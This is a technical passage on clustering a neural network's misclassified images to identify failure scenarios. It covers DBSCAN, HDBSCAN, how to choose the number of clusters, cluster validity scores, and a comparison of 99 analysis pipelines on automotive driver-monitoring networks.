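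where $N$ is the density of the normal distribution. It then recalculates every cluster's weight, centre and covariance from all samples, counting sample $i$ with the weight $r_{ij}$. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

The clusters are elliptical and can differ in size and spread. They can also overlap, which suits failures with two causes. A frame showing a driver in sunglasses in a dark cabin might belong 60 per cent to one cluster and 40 per cent to another, whereas K-means would assign it entirely to one.

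This flexibility requires more data. In ten dimensions, each cluster has 10 numbers for its centre and 55 for its covariance. The 28 frames of the man in the red jacket would be too few to estimate these 65 numbers well. An engineer can reduce the 55 covariance numbers to 10 by ignoring correlations between features, but then the ellipses can only stretch along the feature axes.

### DBSCAN

Ester and colleagues designed DBSCAN for maps and other spatial data, where clusters can have any shape. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of points. DBSCAN then works as follows:

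1. Count the samples within the radius of each sample, including the sample itself. If the count reaches the minimum, the sample is a *core point*.
2. Put core points within the radius of one another into the same cluster, and continue along the chain.
3. Add every other sample that lies within the radius of a core point. These are *border points*.
4. Mark the remaining samples as noise.

With a radius of 0.25 and a minimum of 3 points, the core points are 0.2, 3.2 and 3.4. DBSCAN finds both groups and marks 8 as noise. With a minimum of 4, no point has enough neighbours, so DBSCAN marks everything as noise. Some descriptions of the algorithm don't count the point itself, in which case a minimum of 3 would also mark everything as noise.

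Increasing the radius to 0.45 while keeping the minimum at 4 restores the group of four but not the group of three. The group of three could be a rare failure scenario.

DBSCAN uses one radius for the whole dataset, so Ester and colleagues recommend choosing the settings to suit the sparsest cluster. Two denser clusters then merge if the gap between them is no larger than the radius. They suggest running DBSCAN again inside the merged cluster with a higher minimum number of points.

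### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN examines all radii instead of one. It first finds each sample's *core distance* $d_{\text{core}}$, the smallest radius at which the sample would be a core point. It then replaces the distance between two samples by their *mutual reachability distance*:

$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b) = \max\{d_{\text{core}}(a),\ d_{\text{core}}(b),\ d(a,b)\}.$$

This moves samples in sparse regions away from everything else, so they are less likely to form a chain between clusters. HDBSCAN then builds a single-linkage tree from the new distances. According to *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017), cutting this tree at a given height would produce the same clusters as running DBSCAN\* with that height as the radius. DBSCAN\* is a version of DBSCAN that treats border points as noise.

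HDBSCAN doesn't make a single cut. Malzer and Baum (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*, explain how it simplifies the tree and selects clusters from different heights. As the radius shrinks, clusters lose samples or break apart. A break counts as a split only if both parts have at least the minimum number of samples. Each cluster $C$ then receives a stability score,

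$$S(C) = \sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\min}(x,C)} - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}(C)}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\max}(C)$ is the radius at which the cluster appears and $\varepsilon_{\min}(x,C)$ is the radius at which $x$ leaves it. HDBSCAN selects the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total score.

In the eight-point example, with a minimum cluster size of 3, the point 8 drops out at a radius of 4.6. The other seven split into the two real groups at 2.6, and both groups dissolve at 0.4. Their scores are 6.3 and 8.5, so HDBSCAN selects both. With a minimum of 4, the group of three is too small to be a cluster, so the tree never splits. The usual selection rule excludes the cluster at the top of the tree, so all eight points become noise, including the group of four. An engineer whose errors consist of one large scenario and some scattered mistakes could get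 the same result, though common software has an option to allow a single cluster.

A low minimum cluster size can instead split dense areas too finely. Malzer and Baum clustered about 2,800 pick-up and drop-off locations from a ride-pooling service. With a minimum of 4, HDBSCAN found the small groups along the streets but broke the busy area around the train station into very many tiny clusters. A higher minimum would have prevented this but lost small groups elsewhere. They solve the problem by forbidding splits below a chosen distance, such as five metres. Failure analysis has the same conflict between finding rare scenarios and keeping frequent ones whole, but distances between image features have no unit like metres to guide the choice of threshold.

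| Algorithm | Clusters it suits | Main settings | Stray samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Convex, similar spread | K | Join the nearest cluster |
| Agglomerative | Depends on linkage | Linkage, height of cut | Merge late |
| Gaussian mixture | Elliptical, may overlap | K, type of covariance | Get shares in clusters |
| DBSCAN | Any shape, similar density | Radius, minimum | Noise |
| HDBSCAN | Any shape, varying density | Minimum | Noise |

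### Choosing the number of clusters

The squared error of the best solution always falls as K grows, so an engineer can't choose K by looking for the lowest error. A common rule is to plot the error against K and look for the *knee* or *elbow*, where the curve stops falling steeply. On the eight points, the error is 48.56, 16.75, 0.28 and 0.12 for K = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the knee is at 3.

Attaoui and colleagues automate this rule. They run K-means with K from 5 to 35, fit a smooth curve to the errors, and choose the K where the curve is farthest from a straight line between its ends.

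However, the curve has a knee even when the data contain no clusters. For samples spread evenly over a square, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/K. If the engineer tries every K from $a$ to $b$, this curve is farthest from the straight line joining its endpoints at $K = \sqrt{ab}$. For the range from 5 to 35, the rule would give about 13 clusters where there are none. Extending the range to 70 would raise the result to about 19.

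Schubert tested several rules for choosing K on artificial data, each with two upper limits for K. The table shows the chosen K for a knee rule of this kind, Silhouette, and a corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Silhouette compares each sample's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and BIC penalises extra clusters.

| Rule | 25 groups | Evenly spread data | One bell-shaped cloud |
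|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 8 or 10 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 6 |
| Silhouette | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Corrected BIC | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The silhouette score can't be used to select a single cluster, because computing it requires at least two. BIC did best, but the artificial groups in the test were simple blobs, and it may do worse on failure scenarios with irregular shapes.

Silhouette was also erratic in an application close to failure analysis. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) generated images that a classifier could not confidently assign to either of two classes, reduced their features with UMAP and fitted Gaussian mixtures with 3 to 15 clusters. They chose the settings with the highest Silhouette score. Across 15 combinations of classifier and dataset, the chosen number of clusters was either small, such as 3, or large, such as 15, with no discernible pattern. These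 values are the ends of the permitted range, which suggests that the range influenced the choice.

More than one value of K can be useful. On the data with 25 groups, Schubert found that K = 8 captured the main structure and K = 25 captured the finest divisions. An engineer could use the coarse clusters to plan repairs and the fine ones to check whether a cluster called "hidden eye" contains separate groups for the left and right eye.

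### Choosing DBSCAN's radius and minimum

Ester and colleagues choose the radius by sorting and plotting each sample's distance to its fourth-nearest neighbour. Samples inside clusters have small distances and noise has large ones, so the bend between them suggests a radius. They found the bend very difficult to detect automatically and left the user to identify it.

SAFE sets DBSCAN's radius automatically, using each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour. It then runs DBSCAN with several values for the minimum number of points and keeps the result with the highest Silhouette score. For the 1,580 head-pose errors, this gave a radius of 0.9 and a minimum of 9 points.

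Choosing the radius from nearest-neighbour distances can make it too small, because a core point needs several neighbours within the radius. On the eight points, the nearest neighbour is 0.2 away for every point except 8, so the rule suggests a radius of about 0.2. With that radius and a minimum of 4, every point is noise. The third-nearest neighbours suggest a radius of 0.6, which at least keeps the group of four. Near-duplicates make the problem worse, because if many errors are consecutive video frames, the nearest-neighbour distances mostly measure how little the picture changes between frames.

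The distance plot may also have no clear bend. In *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited*, Schubert and colleagues (2017) found none when they plotted the distances for a set of household data. After enlarging the plot, they judged that any radius between about 500 and 2,000 was defensible, and they advise choosing a value towards the lower end.

One rule sets DBSCAN's minimum number of points to twice the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions this gives 20, so a scenario with only 15 errors could not form a cluster. For SAFE's 256 dimensions it gives 512, almost a third of the head-pose errors. The rule is meant to smooth the density estimate, which conflicts with finding rare failures.

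Choosing the minimum by Silhouette has a different weakness. If the calculation leaves out noise, DBSCAN can score well by discarding every difficult sample. Two tight clusters of 20 frames each would get an excellent score even if the other 360 frames were noise. If the software treats noise as one more cluster, scattered errors lower the score, which favours settings that force them into clusters. The engineer should look at the amount of noise as well as the score.

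*DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* gives two warning signs of a bad result: less than 1 or more than 30 per cent noise, and a largest cluster with more than 20 to 50 per cent of the clustered samples. The invented driver-monitoring analysis shows neither sign, with 9 per cent noise and 17 per cent of the clustered frames in the largest cluster. The second sign is less reliable for failures, because one cause may account for a large share of them. In a set of 865 head-pose errors that Attaoui and colleagues studied, 431 had a head angle close to the same border between classes.

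### What to do with noise points

DBSCAN and HDBSCAN mark an error as noise when the test set contains too few similar errors, but the error may still be dangerous. Attaoui and colleagues show ten images of an eye in an unusual position, which form a cluster if the minimum number of points is 10 or lower and become noise if it is higher. They think a higher minimum is unlikely because SAFE derives it from all dense regions, including the one these images form.

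A group of ten images has little influence on which minimum cluster size gives the best average silhouette score. Silhouette scores range from -1 to 1, so ten of the gaze network's 5,371 errors can change the average by at most 0.004, and the larger clusters effectively determine the minimum. Even a minimum of 9 excludes some known conditions. For example, six of the 865 head-pose errors had the head near one end of its range of angles, too few to form their own cluster.

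How to handle noise, the samples left out of every cluster, depends on the purpose of the analysis. For a safety analysis, an engineer should look at all 35 of the driver-monitoring classifier's noise frames, which is less work than looking at five frames from each of the nine clusters. If there are hundreds of noise samples, clustering them again with a lower minimum cluster size may reveal small groups. Assigning them to the nearest cluster produces a tidier result but hides which errors didn't fit.

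For retraining, SAFE assigns new images to the cluster with the nearest core point. Errors marked as noise have no core points, so SAFE doesn't look for more images like them. The driver-monitoring classifier has nine faults if you ignore the noise frames and 44 if you count each one as a separate fault. Anyone who reports such a count should say which convention they used.

### Failure patterns in a neighbour graph

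Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, let the user decide how much evidence a failure pattern requires. Their definition has three parts:

1. Link two samples if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours.
2. Remove all the samples that the model classified correctly.
3. Call any connected group of at least $M$ errors a failure pattern, and treat the remaining errors as noise.

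The number of neighbours, $k$, sets how tight a pattern must be. On the eight points, with $M = 3$, two or three neighbours give the two real groups and leave out the point at 8. With four neighbours, 0.4 and 3.0 become linked and the groups merge. If $k$ is high enough, all the errors form a single pattern. Users can apply a stricter test by requiring every error in a pattern to be linked to every other. With two neighbours, the group of three would pass, but the group of four would fail because 3.0 and 3.6 aren't linked.

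The method needs no radius, so patterns can differ in density. It also uses the correctly classified samples. An error surrounded by these samples is linked mostly to them, and the second step removes those links. Patterns therefore tend to appear where errors are concentrated, whereas DBSCAN on the errors alone can find a cluster in a region where the model is usually right.

Nguyen and Nguyen applied the definition to 15 datasets of about 6,000 samples each, with $M = 10$ and between 7 and 24 neighbours. Their reported ratios imply that between 13 and 79 per cent of the errors belonged to a pattern. They varied the number of neighbours to create easier and harder tests, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many errors really share a cause. In the dataset with the lowest share, the four patterns were blonde women with tanned skin, women wearing earrings, tilted photographs and dark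 backgrounds.

The definition is part of a method for finding patterns before anyone has labelled the data. The method selects images for people to label, balancing images near known errors against unexplored ones. After people had labelled 10 per cent of the samples, the best version found 24 per cent of the patterns on average, compared with 1 per cent for random selection.

### Testing stability

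Reseeding means running the same algorithm on the same errors from different random starting points. It matters for K-means and Gaussian mixtures because they can stop at different solutions. It is almost pointless for DBSCAN because only border points within reach of two clusters can switch clusters, so identical results from ten runs are no evidence that the clusters are real.

Resampling tests whether the clusters depend on which errors happened to be in the test set. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the general procedure. For the driver-monitoring classifier, an engineer could draw 20 random subsamples of 320 frames from the 400 errors, run the whole pipeline on each, and compare every pair of clusterings on the frames that both subsamples contain.

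One way to compare them is the *minimal matching distance*. For two clusterings $A$ and $B$ of the same $n$ samples, it is

$$d(A,B) = \min_\pi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[A(x_i) \ne \pi(B(x_i))\right],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of renumbering the clusters. Two subsamples share about 256 frames. If 26 of them are in different clusters after the best renumbering, the distance is 0.10. The average over all pairs measures the instability of the pipeline. Checking each cluster's overlap with its best match, as with repeated runs of UMAP, also shows which clusters are responsible.

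Instability tends to rise with K even in data without clusters, so comparing raw values favours a small K. One remedy is to divide each value by the instability measured after shuffling each feature separately. Von Luxburg notes that, in her experience, normalizing often makes no difference, and that nobody had convincingly compared the many versions of the procedure.

Resampling can leave too few images of a rare failure to form a cluster. If a scenario has ten images and DBSCAN's minimum is nine, only about 37 per cent of the subsamples will contain enough of them. Using subsamples with 95 per cent of the errors, or adding slight noise to the features instead, disrupts small clusters less, but very small changes make any result look stable.

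Instability is a good reason to reject a clustering, but a stable clustering can also be wrong, so stability alone is weak evidence for accepting it. On the eight points, the best K-means solution with K = 2 merges the two real groups, and it still does so when any one of those seven points is removed. Von Luxburg gives a similar example with three clusters, two of which are close together. With K = 2, an ideal K-means algorithm merges those two every time.

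### Why no algorithm suits every purpose

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have all of these properties:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- *Richness*: for every possible division of the samples into clusters, some set of distances produces it.
- *Consistency*: the clusters stay the same if samples in the same cluster move closer together and samples in different clusters move further apart.

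Richness, scale invariance and consistency conflict. By richness, the algorithm must put all the samples into one cluster for some set of distances, and each sample into its own cluster for another. If we multiply the second set by a small enough number, every distance falls below its counterpart in the first set. By scale invariance, each sample must still be alone. But compared with the first set, the scaled distances only bring samples in the same cluster closer together, so by consistency all the samples must stay in one cluster.

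The purpose of the clustering determines which property an engineer can give up. K-means with a fixed K lacks richness, since it can only return K clusters. That does little harm if the engineer wants ten groups from which to choose images for retraining, but it rules the method out for counting faults, because the engineer would have to specify the number in advance. DBSCAN with a fixed radius lacks scale invariance. If the eight points are multiplied by ten and the radius stays at 0.25, DBSCAN labels them all as noise. A fixed radius can still be sensible for comparing two versions of a classifier on the same features, where a given distance means the same thing both times.

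Consistency is the easiest property to do without. Suppose a cluster contains faces with a hidden left eye and faces with a hidden right eye, and better features bring the images within each group closer together without changing the distance between the groups. A consistent method must still keep both groups in one cluster, even if an engineer would rather split them and treat each separately.

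## Measuring the quality of the clusters

An engineer who has clustered real errors doesn't know what caused them and can therefore compute only *internal* scores, which compare distances within and between clusters. Researchers who test pipelines often use errors with known causes, so they can also compute *external* scores, which measure how well the clusters match those causes.

### Silhouette

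The Silhouette score of a sample $i$ is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\ b(i)\}},$$

where $a(i)$ is its average distance to the other samples in its cluster and $b(i)$ is its average distance to the samples in the nearest other cluster. If a frame from the sunglasses cluster is on average 1 away from the rest of its cluster and 4 away from the dark-cabin frames, its score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. A score near 0 means that the frame lies between two clusters, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster than to its own.

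The score for a whole clustering is usually the average over all samples, which gives small clusters little influence. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (Wang and Ye, 2024) instead averages the scores within each cluster and then averages those results across clusters. A cluster of ten frames then counts as much as one of 400, which suits a search for rare failure scenarios.

Silhouette favours compact, roughly spherical clusters because it averages over all distances within a cluster. Suppose the driver's head turns slowly in two failure scenarios, and the frames from each scenario form a row in the feature space. The rows are parallel and 2 apart, and each is 10 long with 100 evenly spaced frames. The correct clusters, one per row, score about 0.2. Splitting both rows in the middle and grouping the two left halves into one cluster and the two right halves into another scores about 0.5, although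 each cluster then mixes the two scenarios.

### DBCV

DBCV (Density-Based Clustering Validation) looks at the weakest connection inside a cluster instead of the average distance. It uses the same kind of mutual reachability distance as HDBSCAN and joins the samples of each cluster with the shortest possible network of links. It then removes the samples at the ends of the network to reduce the effect of outliers. If $l$ is the longest remaining link in a cluster and $g$ is the smallest gap between that cluster and any other, the cluster's score is

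$$\frac{g-l}{\max\{g,\ l\}}.$$

The overall score weights each cluster by its share of all samples. With plain distances for simplicity, the two rows have links of 0.1 and a gap of 2 between them, so they score 0.95. Each mixed cluster needs a link of 2 to connect its two half-rows, and the clusters are only 0.1 apart, so they score −0.95. *DISCO* (Beer, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast on a set of rings. DBCV gives the rings a higher score, while Silhouette gives a higher score to K-means clusters that cut across the rings like slices of a pie.

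DBCV depends on one link and one gap per cluster, so a few frames between two clusters can lower it a lot. Such frames are common among errors near a class border. The shortest network is also not always unique, and Beer and colleagues found that shuffling the samples changed DBCV's value.

The choice of score may affect how K-means and DBSCAN compare. Silhouette gives higher values to compact clusters, the kind K-means is designed to find, while DBCV gives higher values to the dense, connected regions that DBSCAN is designed to find.

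### Scores from different feature spaces

Dimensionality reduction can raise an internal score without improving the clusters. Suppose a projection shrinks the average distance from one sunglasses frame to the rest of its cluster from 1 to 0.25, but leaves its average distance to the dark-cabin frames at 4. The frame's Silhouette score rises from 0.75 to 0.94, although no frame has changed cluster. UMAP with a low `min_dist` tends to have this effect.

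High-dimensional features have the opposite effect. When all distances are similar, $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, so an average distance of 10 within the cluster and 10.5 to the nearest other cluster gives a score of only 0.05. The same groups could score far higher after the features are reduced to two dimensions.

Attaoui and colleagues ran into this problem when they ran K-means with different numbers of principal components and kept ten because that gave the highest Silhouette score. Each number of components defines a different space, so the scores may partly reflect the change in distances. They also found similar Silhouette scores before and after reducing the head-pose features to two dimensions with UMAP, and concluded that two dimensions kept the relevant structure. This doesn't follow, because two different sets of clusters can have the same score.

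Wang and Ye prove that even if a score ranks all clusterings correctly within each of two spaces, comparing one clustering's score in the first space with another's in the second can give the wrong order, however many samples there are.

They also measured the effect on image collections using JULE and DEPICT, two methods that learn features and clusters together. They varied each method's training settings or its number of clusters, then checked whether ranking the results by Silhouette score gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with the true classes. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

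| Space used for scoring | JULE, settings | DEPICT, settings | JULE, number of clusters | DEPICT, number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Each result's own space | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| Average over all learned spaces | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Scoring every result in the same set of spaces worked best in all four tests. Wang and Ye propose a more elaborate method that keeps only spaces whose rankings agree, but for this version of Silhouette it clearly beat the plain average in only one of the four tests. An engineer comparing PCA with UMAP could simply score both clusterings in the original features, the PCA space and the UMAP space, and average each clustering's three scores. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiment measured agreement with classes such as digits or people, and failure scenarios may be much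 less distinct.

### Noise points

Leaving out difficult samples can also raise a score. For example, the Silhouette score might be 0.6 with a DBSCAN setting that leaves out 35 of 400 errors, but 0.8 with one that leaves out 200.

Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, correct for this by multiplying the score by the share of samples in clusters:

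$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} \times \frac{N-N_{\text{noise}}}{N}.$$

The two settings then score 0.55 and 0.40. DBCV already includes this correction, which in effect gives each noise point a score of 0. Simpson and colleagues prefer this to treating the noise points as one more cluster. They also reject counting each noise point as its own cluster, which distorts the separation between clusters.

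The correction lowers the score even when the algorithm is right to leave a sample out. If the 35 leftover frames are unrelated mistakes, a perfect result still loses 9 per cent of its score. Beer and colleagues designed DISCO to assess whether each noise label is justified. It gives a noise point a high score only if the point's surroundings are sparser than those of any clustered sample and no chain of dense points connects it to a cluster. If DBSCAN marks a tight group of rare failures as noise because the group is too small, DISCO can give those failures low scores, whereas the simple correction treats them like any other noise.

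### Criticism of internal scores

Checking whether a score ranks the best clustering first is an incomplete test, because a pipeline may never produce that clustering. Simpson and colleagues give an example in which Silhouette and the older Dunn index both rank the true clustering first. If it were missing from the list, the clustering ranked first by Silhouette would have an agreement with the truth of nearly 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the one ranked first by Dunn would be below 0.6. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and agreement with the true clustering was 0.77 for Silhouette and 0.04 for Dunn.

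High correlations can also mislead. On another dataset, the Ratkowsky–Lance index had a correlation of 0.93 with the true agreement, but it simply decreased as the number of clusters grew, so it would have been little help in telling good clusterings from bad ones.

These comparisons depend on which grouping is treated as correct. Many studies use class labels, but Simpson and colleagues point out that the clusters in a dataset need not match its classes. They instead generated artificial data from known distributions, which makes the correct grouping clear but assumes that a cluster is a set of samples from the same distribution. An engineer may care more about whether two groups need different fixes, which no internal score measures.

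### TopoMap

De Vita and colleagues tried several standard scores for choosing the number of clusters, and none worked reliably on all their datasets. Their tool, TopoMap, instead judges clusters by whether a neural network can tell them apart. It groups all inputs, right and wrong, and works as follows:

1. Reduce and cluster the inputs with one combination of methods and settings.
2. Train a network to predict each input's cluster from the original input, such as the pixels of an image.
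3. For every pair of clusters, measure the network's accuracy on test inputs, giving both clusters equal weight.
4. Record the accuracy for the hardest pair, and choose the combination for which this number is highest.

Weighting the clusters equally prevents high accuracy on a large cluster from hiding low accuracy on a small one. If the network correctly classifies 30 of 40 inputs from one cluster and 5 of 10 from the other, its plain accuracy is 70 per cent, but its weighted accuracy is the average of 75 and 50 per cent, or 62.5 per cent. TopoMap also largely avoids the comparability problem, because the network receives the original inputs regardless of which reduction produced the clusters.

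The table shows the combination that TopoMap chose for each dataset.

| Data | Reduction | Clusters | Silhouette | Accuracy on hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | SVD | 90 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Small photographs | PCA | 40 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Voice recordings | t-SNE | 40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| News articles | PCA | 138 | −0.09 | 0.68 |
| Road images | t-SNE | 9 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Eye images | LDA | 27 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

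SVD is a linear method similar to PCA, and LDA is a linear method that uses the class labels to separate the classes. t-SNE has the two highest Silhouette scores, probably more because it forms tight clumps than because its clusters are better. For the voice recordings, the network did worse than guessing on the hardest pair of clusters, so the claim by De Vita and colleagues that every dataset yielded distinguishable clusters is too strong. However, the average over all pairs was at least 0.98 on every dataset. The minimum is a harsh measure when there are many small clusters. The 40 voice clusters form 780 pairs and average only 34 test recordings each, so the network could do badly on one pair partly by chance.

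To test whether people see the same differences, De Vita and colleagues recruited 20 people online for each of four questionnaires. For each pair of clusters, participants saw 15 example images from both and then sorted 20 new ones. On handwritten digits, the correlation between human and network accuracy was 0.74, and people also found a pair more difficult when it was hard for the network. On small photographs, the correlation was only 0.35, just short of statistical significance, and perceived difficulty was unrelated to the network's accuracy. A network can evidently separate photographs by features that people don't notice, so an engineer may be unable to name a cluster's theme even when the network's accuracy is high.

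The team also tested whether the clusters concentrate failures. They created faulty versions of each model, for example by changing the learning rate or corrupting training labels. They then ranked the clusters by the number of inputs that the faulty version got wrong more often than the original did. On average, the top-ranked clusters needed to expose a fault contained about 9 per cent of the test inputs. Random selections of the same size exposed the fault 65 per cent of the time. But this comparison favours TopoMap, because the ranking uses the faulty model's failures. Ranking random groups of inputs in the same way would have been a fairer baseline.

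### Purity, coverage and redundancy

When the causes are known, *purity* measures how uniform a cluster is. Attaoui and colleagues define the purity of a cluster $C$ as

$$P_C = \max_f \frac{|C_f|}{|C|},$$

where $C_f$ is the set of images in the cluster that belong to failure scenario $f$. A cluster with 45 frames of sunglasses and five of dark cabins has a purity of 0.9.

*Coverage* is the share of known scenarios that at least one cluster captures. In their tests with altered images, Attaoui and colleagues count a scenario as captured if it makes up at least 90 per cent of some cluster. The *redundancy ratio* is the number of clusters divided by the number of captured scenarios, so a ratio of 3 means the engineer will see each scenario about three times.

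Purity is easy to maximise by making clusters smaller. If each of the 400 errors forms its own cluster, every cluster has a purity of 1. Coverage is also 100 per cent, because every scenario has a pure cluster. But this clustering saves the engineer no work, which is reflected in the high redundancy ratio of 400/8, or 50, when there are eight scenarios.

The same trade-off occurs in real pipelines on a smaller scale. Attaoui and colleagues report the ratio of clusters to captured scenarios for eight pipelines. The lowest was 1.12, from a K-means pipeline that produced 19 clusters but captured only 17 of 29 scenarios. The highest was 11.83, from an HDBSCAN pipeline that produced 284 clusters and captured 24 scenarios. The team considers redundant clusters easy to inspect, because an animation can show all of a cluster's images in quick succession. That is reasonable for safety analysis, but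 it doesn't help someone who counts each cluster as a separate fault.

Average purity also depends on whether clusters are weighted by size. Attaoui and colleagues weight all clusters equally. Ten pure clusters of two images each and one cluster of 60 images with a purity of 0.5 then have an average purity of 0.95, although only 50 of the 80 images (63 per cent) belong to the main scenario of their cluster.

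Purity also needs a baseline, which is the purity of a randomly chosen cluster. In one test of the drowsiness network, 279 of the 283 errors shared a suspected cause, a pupil mostly covered by an eyelid. A random cluster of those errors would have a purity of about 0.99, so high purity in this case is not evidence that the pipeline works. The test also included a second scenario that overlapped the first, and a pipeline had to capture both to get full coverage.

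### Precision at 10

Studies of slice discovery often report *precision at 10*. For each known slice, the researchers take the ten highest-ranked samples in every discovered group, count how many belong to the slice, and keep the best group. Konforti and colleagues write it as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\max_j \frac{|O_j \cap S_i^*|}{10},$$

where $S_i^*$ is one of $T$ known slices and $O_j$ contains the top ten samples of group $j$.

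This suits an engineer who will look at only a few images per cluster. It gives little information about the rest of the cluster, which matters for retraining and can be far less uniform, as it was in Domino's groups on Waterbirds.

Taking the best group also rewards methods that return many groups. If a slice makes up 20 per cent of the samples, a group of ten random samples will contain two of its members on average. The best of 20 such groups will contain between four and five on average, which gives a precision of about 0.45 by chance. A comparison should therefore limit all methods to the same number of groups or report what random groups would score.

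Konforti and colleagues used the Silhouette score to choose the number of groups, from 2 to 20, for most of the other methods. This may have put Domino at a disadvantage, because Domino also groups samples by their labels and predictions, and Silhouette could favour a number that suits the features alone.

### Where known causes come from

Altered images give the clearest evidence of what caused a failure. Attaoui and colleagues altered only images that the network had classified correctly, so the alteration must have contributed to each new failure. But the alterations are more uniform than real conditions. For example, they darkened images by always multiplying the brightness by 0.3, whereas real cabins range from dim to black, and the driver may also be wearing sunglasses. Clusters of altered images are therefore probably easier to find than clusters of unaltered ones.

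Simulator settings make it possible to study failures in unaltered images. The simulator records values such as the head angle, and Attaoui and colleagues assigned an image to a scenario if a value was close to one they considered unsafe, such as the border between two classes. The causes identified this way are educated guesses. An image can belong to several scenarios or to none, and only 865 of the head-pose network's 1,580 errors belonged to a suspected scenario. Some of the others may have come from shadows, which depend on several settings.

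Synthetic benchmarks such as SpotCheck plant the cause of failure in the training data. Konforti and colleagues chose the misleading colours and rare digit pairs in MNIST-Sum, so they knew which weakness the model was likely to learn. This knowledge supports a claim about the model's faults better than a property of the test images does. However, synthetic benchmarks are less realistic, since few real datasets have such simple images or so few things that can go wrong.

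Annotated attributes allow tests on real photographs, but an attribute that is more common among failures may not cause them. In Waterbirds, the usual known slices are land birds on water and water birds on land. Konforti and colleagues found that their model classified about 80 per cent of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain the failures. In one group of errors, the model had wrongly predicted that land birds were medium-sized, and about 94 per cent of medium-sized birds in this dataset are water birds. A method that groups these errors by the mistake about size may have found a better explanation than the background, but it would score lower against the known slices if the group contained birds on both backgrounds.

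## Comparing every combination of steps

The best method for one step of a pipeline may depend on the choices at the other two steps. The most direct way to find out is to run every combination on failures with known causes. Attaoui and colleagues did this with 99 pipelines in *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis*, released in 2023 and published in a software-engineering journal in June 2024.

### The pipelines

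The feature step has 11 options. Eight come from four networks pretrained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each with and without fine-tuning. The other three are an autoencoder and two kinds of relevance heatmap, one of which uses the layer that HUDD selects. The reduction step can be PCA, UMAP or nothing, and the clustering algorithm can be K-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN. This gives 11 × 3 × 3 = 99 pipelines, compared with 15 if one pipeline were the starting point and only one step were changed at a time.

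The comparison only partly covers the team's own earlier methods, HUDD and SAFE. It leaves out HUDD's hierarchical clustering, so the heatmap pipelines don't test HUDD in its original form. SAFE's combination of VGG-16, PCA and DBSCAN is included, but that combination scored below 90 per cent on both purity and coverage.

### The networks and the injected causes

All six tested networks come from the car industry, and the sensing company IEE supplied two of them. Three monitor the driver, to detect gaze direction, head pose or drowsiness. The other three detect an unattended child on the back seat, predict the steering angle, and detect a car's position.

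The team injected nine causes of failure. Four of them change the whole image (noise, blur, darkness, and scaling, which imitates a misconfigured camera). The other five add something to the scene, such as a mask on a face or an everyday object on the back seat. Not every cause applies to every network, since road images, for example, have no faces to mask. Each applicable pairing of a network and a cause is one failure scenario, for a total of 29. The four whole-image causes can be applied to any image, so they could account for as many as 24 of these.

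In the main experiment, all of a network's injected scenarios had the same number of images. The team also mixed in unaltered images that the network had misclassified, because an engineer's data would contain errors from both unforeseen conditions and older weaknesses.

### Which step matters most

A list of the best pipelines wouldn't show which step made them good. Attaoui and colleagues therefore fitted a decision tree that predicts a pipeline's average purity from four properties: its feature extractor, whether the extractor was fine-tuned, its reduction method and its clustering algorithm. At each branch, a statistical test finds the property most strongly associated with purity, and the tree splits the pipelines into two groups by that property. The tree stops growing when no association is significant or it is four levels deep.

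The tree first split the pipelines by whether they used fine-tuning, so that choice has the strongest association with purity. It then split the pipelines without fine-tuning by feature extractor and the fine-tuned ones by clustering algorithm. The table gives the team's reported purity for each branch.

| Branch | Pipelines | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features, not fine-tuned | 36 | 50% | 80% | 96% |
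| Autoencoder or heatmaps | 27 | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, with DBSCAN or HDBSCAN | 24 | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, with K-means | 12 | 22% | 27% | 29% |

Some of these numbers disagree with the team's full list of results. In the full list, the median for autoencoders and heatmaps is about 52 per cent, and the best fine-tuned pipeline reaches only 44.9 per cent. The full list is more believable, at least for fine-tuning. The team reports an effect size of 1.00 between the first branch and each fine-tuned branch, which means that practically every pipeline in the first branch had a higher purity than every fine-tuned one. That would be impossible if a fine-tuned pipeline had reached 80 per cent while some in the first branch had only 50. The branches rank in the same order in both sources, but the advantage of ordinary pretrained features is larger than it appears in the table.

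The team also reports very small p-values for the differences between branches. These overstate the evidence, because the tree's splits were selected to make the groups differ and the tests then used the same 99 results. The pipelines also aren't independent, since many share an extractor or an algorithm.

These poor results for fine-tuning concern causes that were missing from the fine-tuning data. The experiment provides little evidence about how well fine-tuning would work for an engineer who already has labelled images of dark cabins and wants to group further dark-cabin failures.

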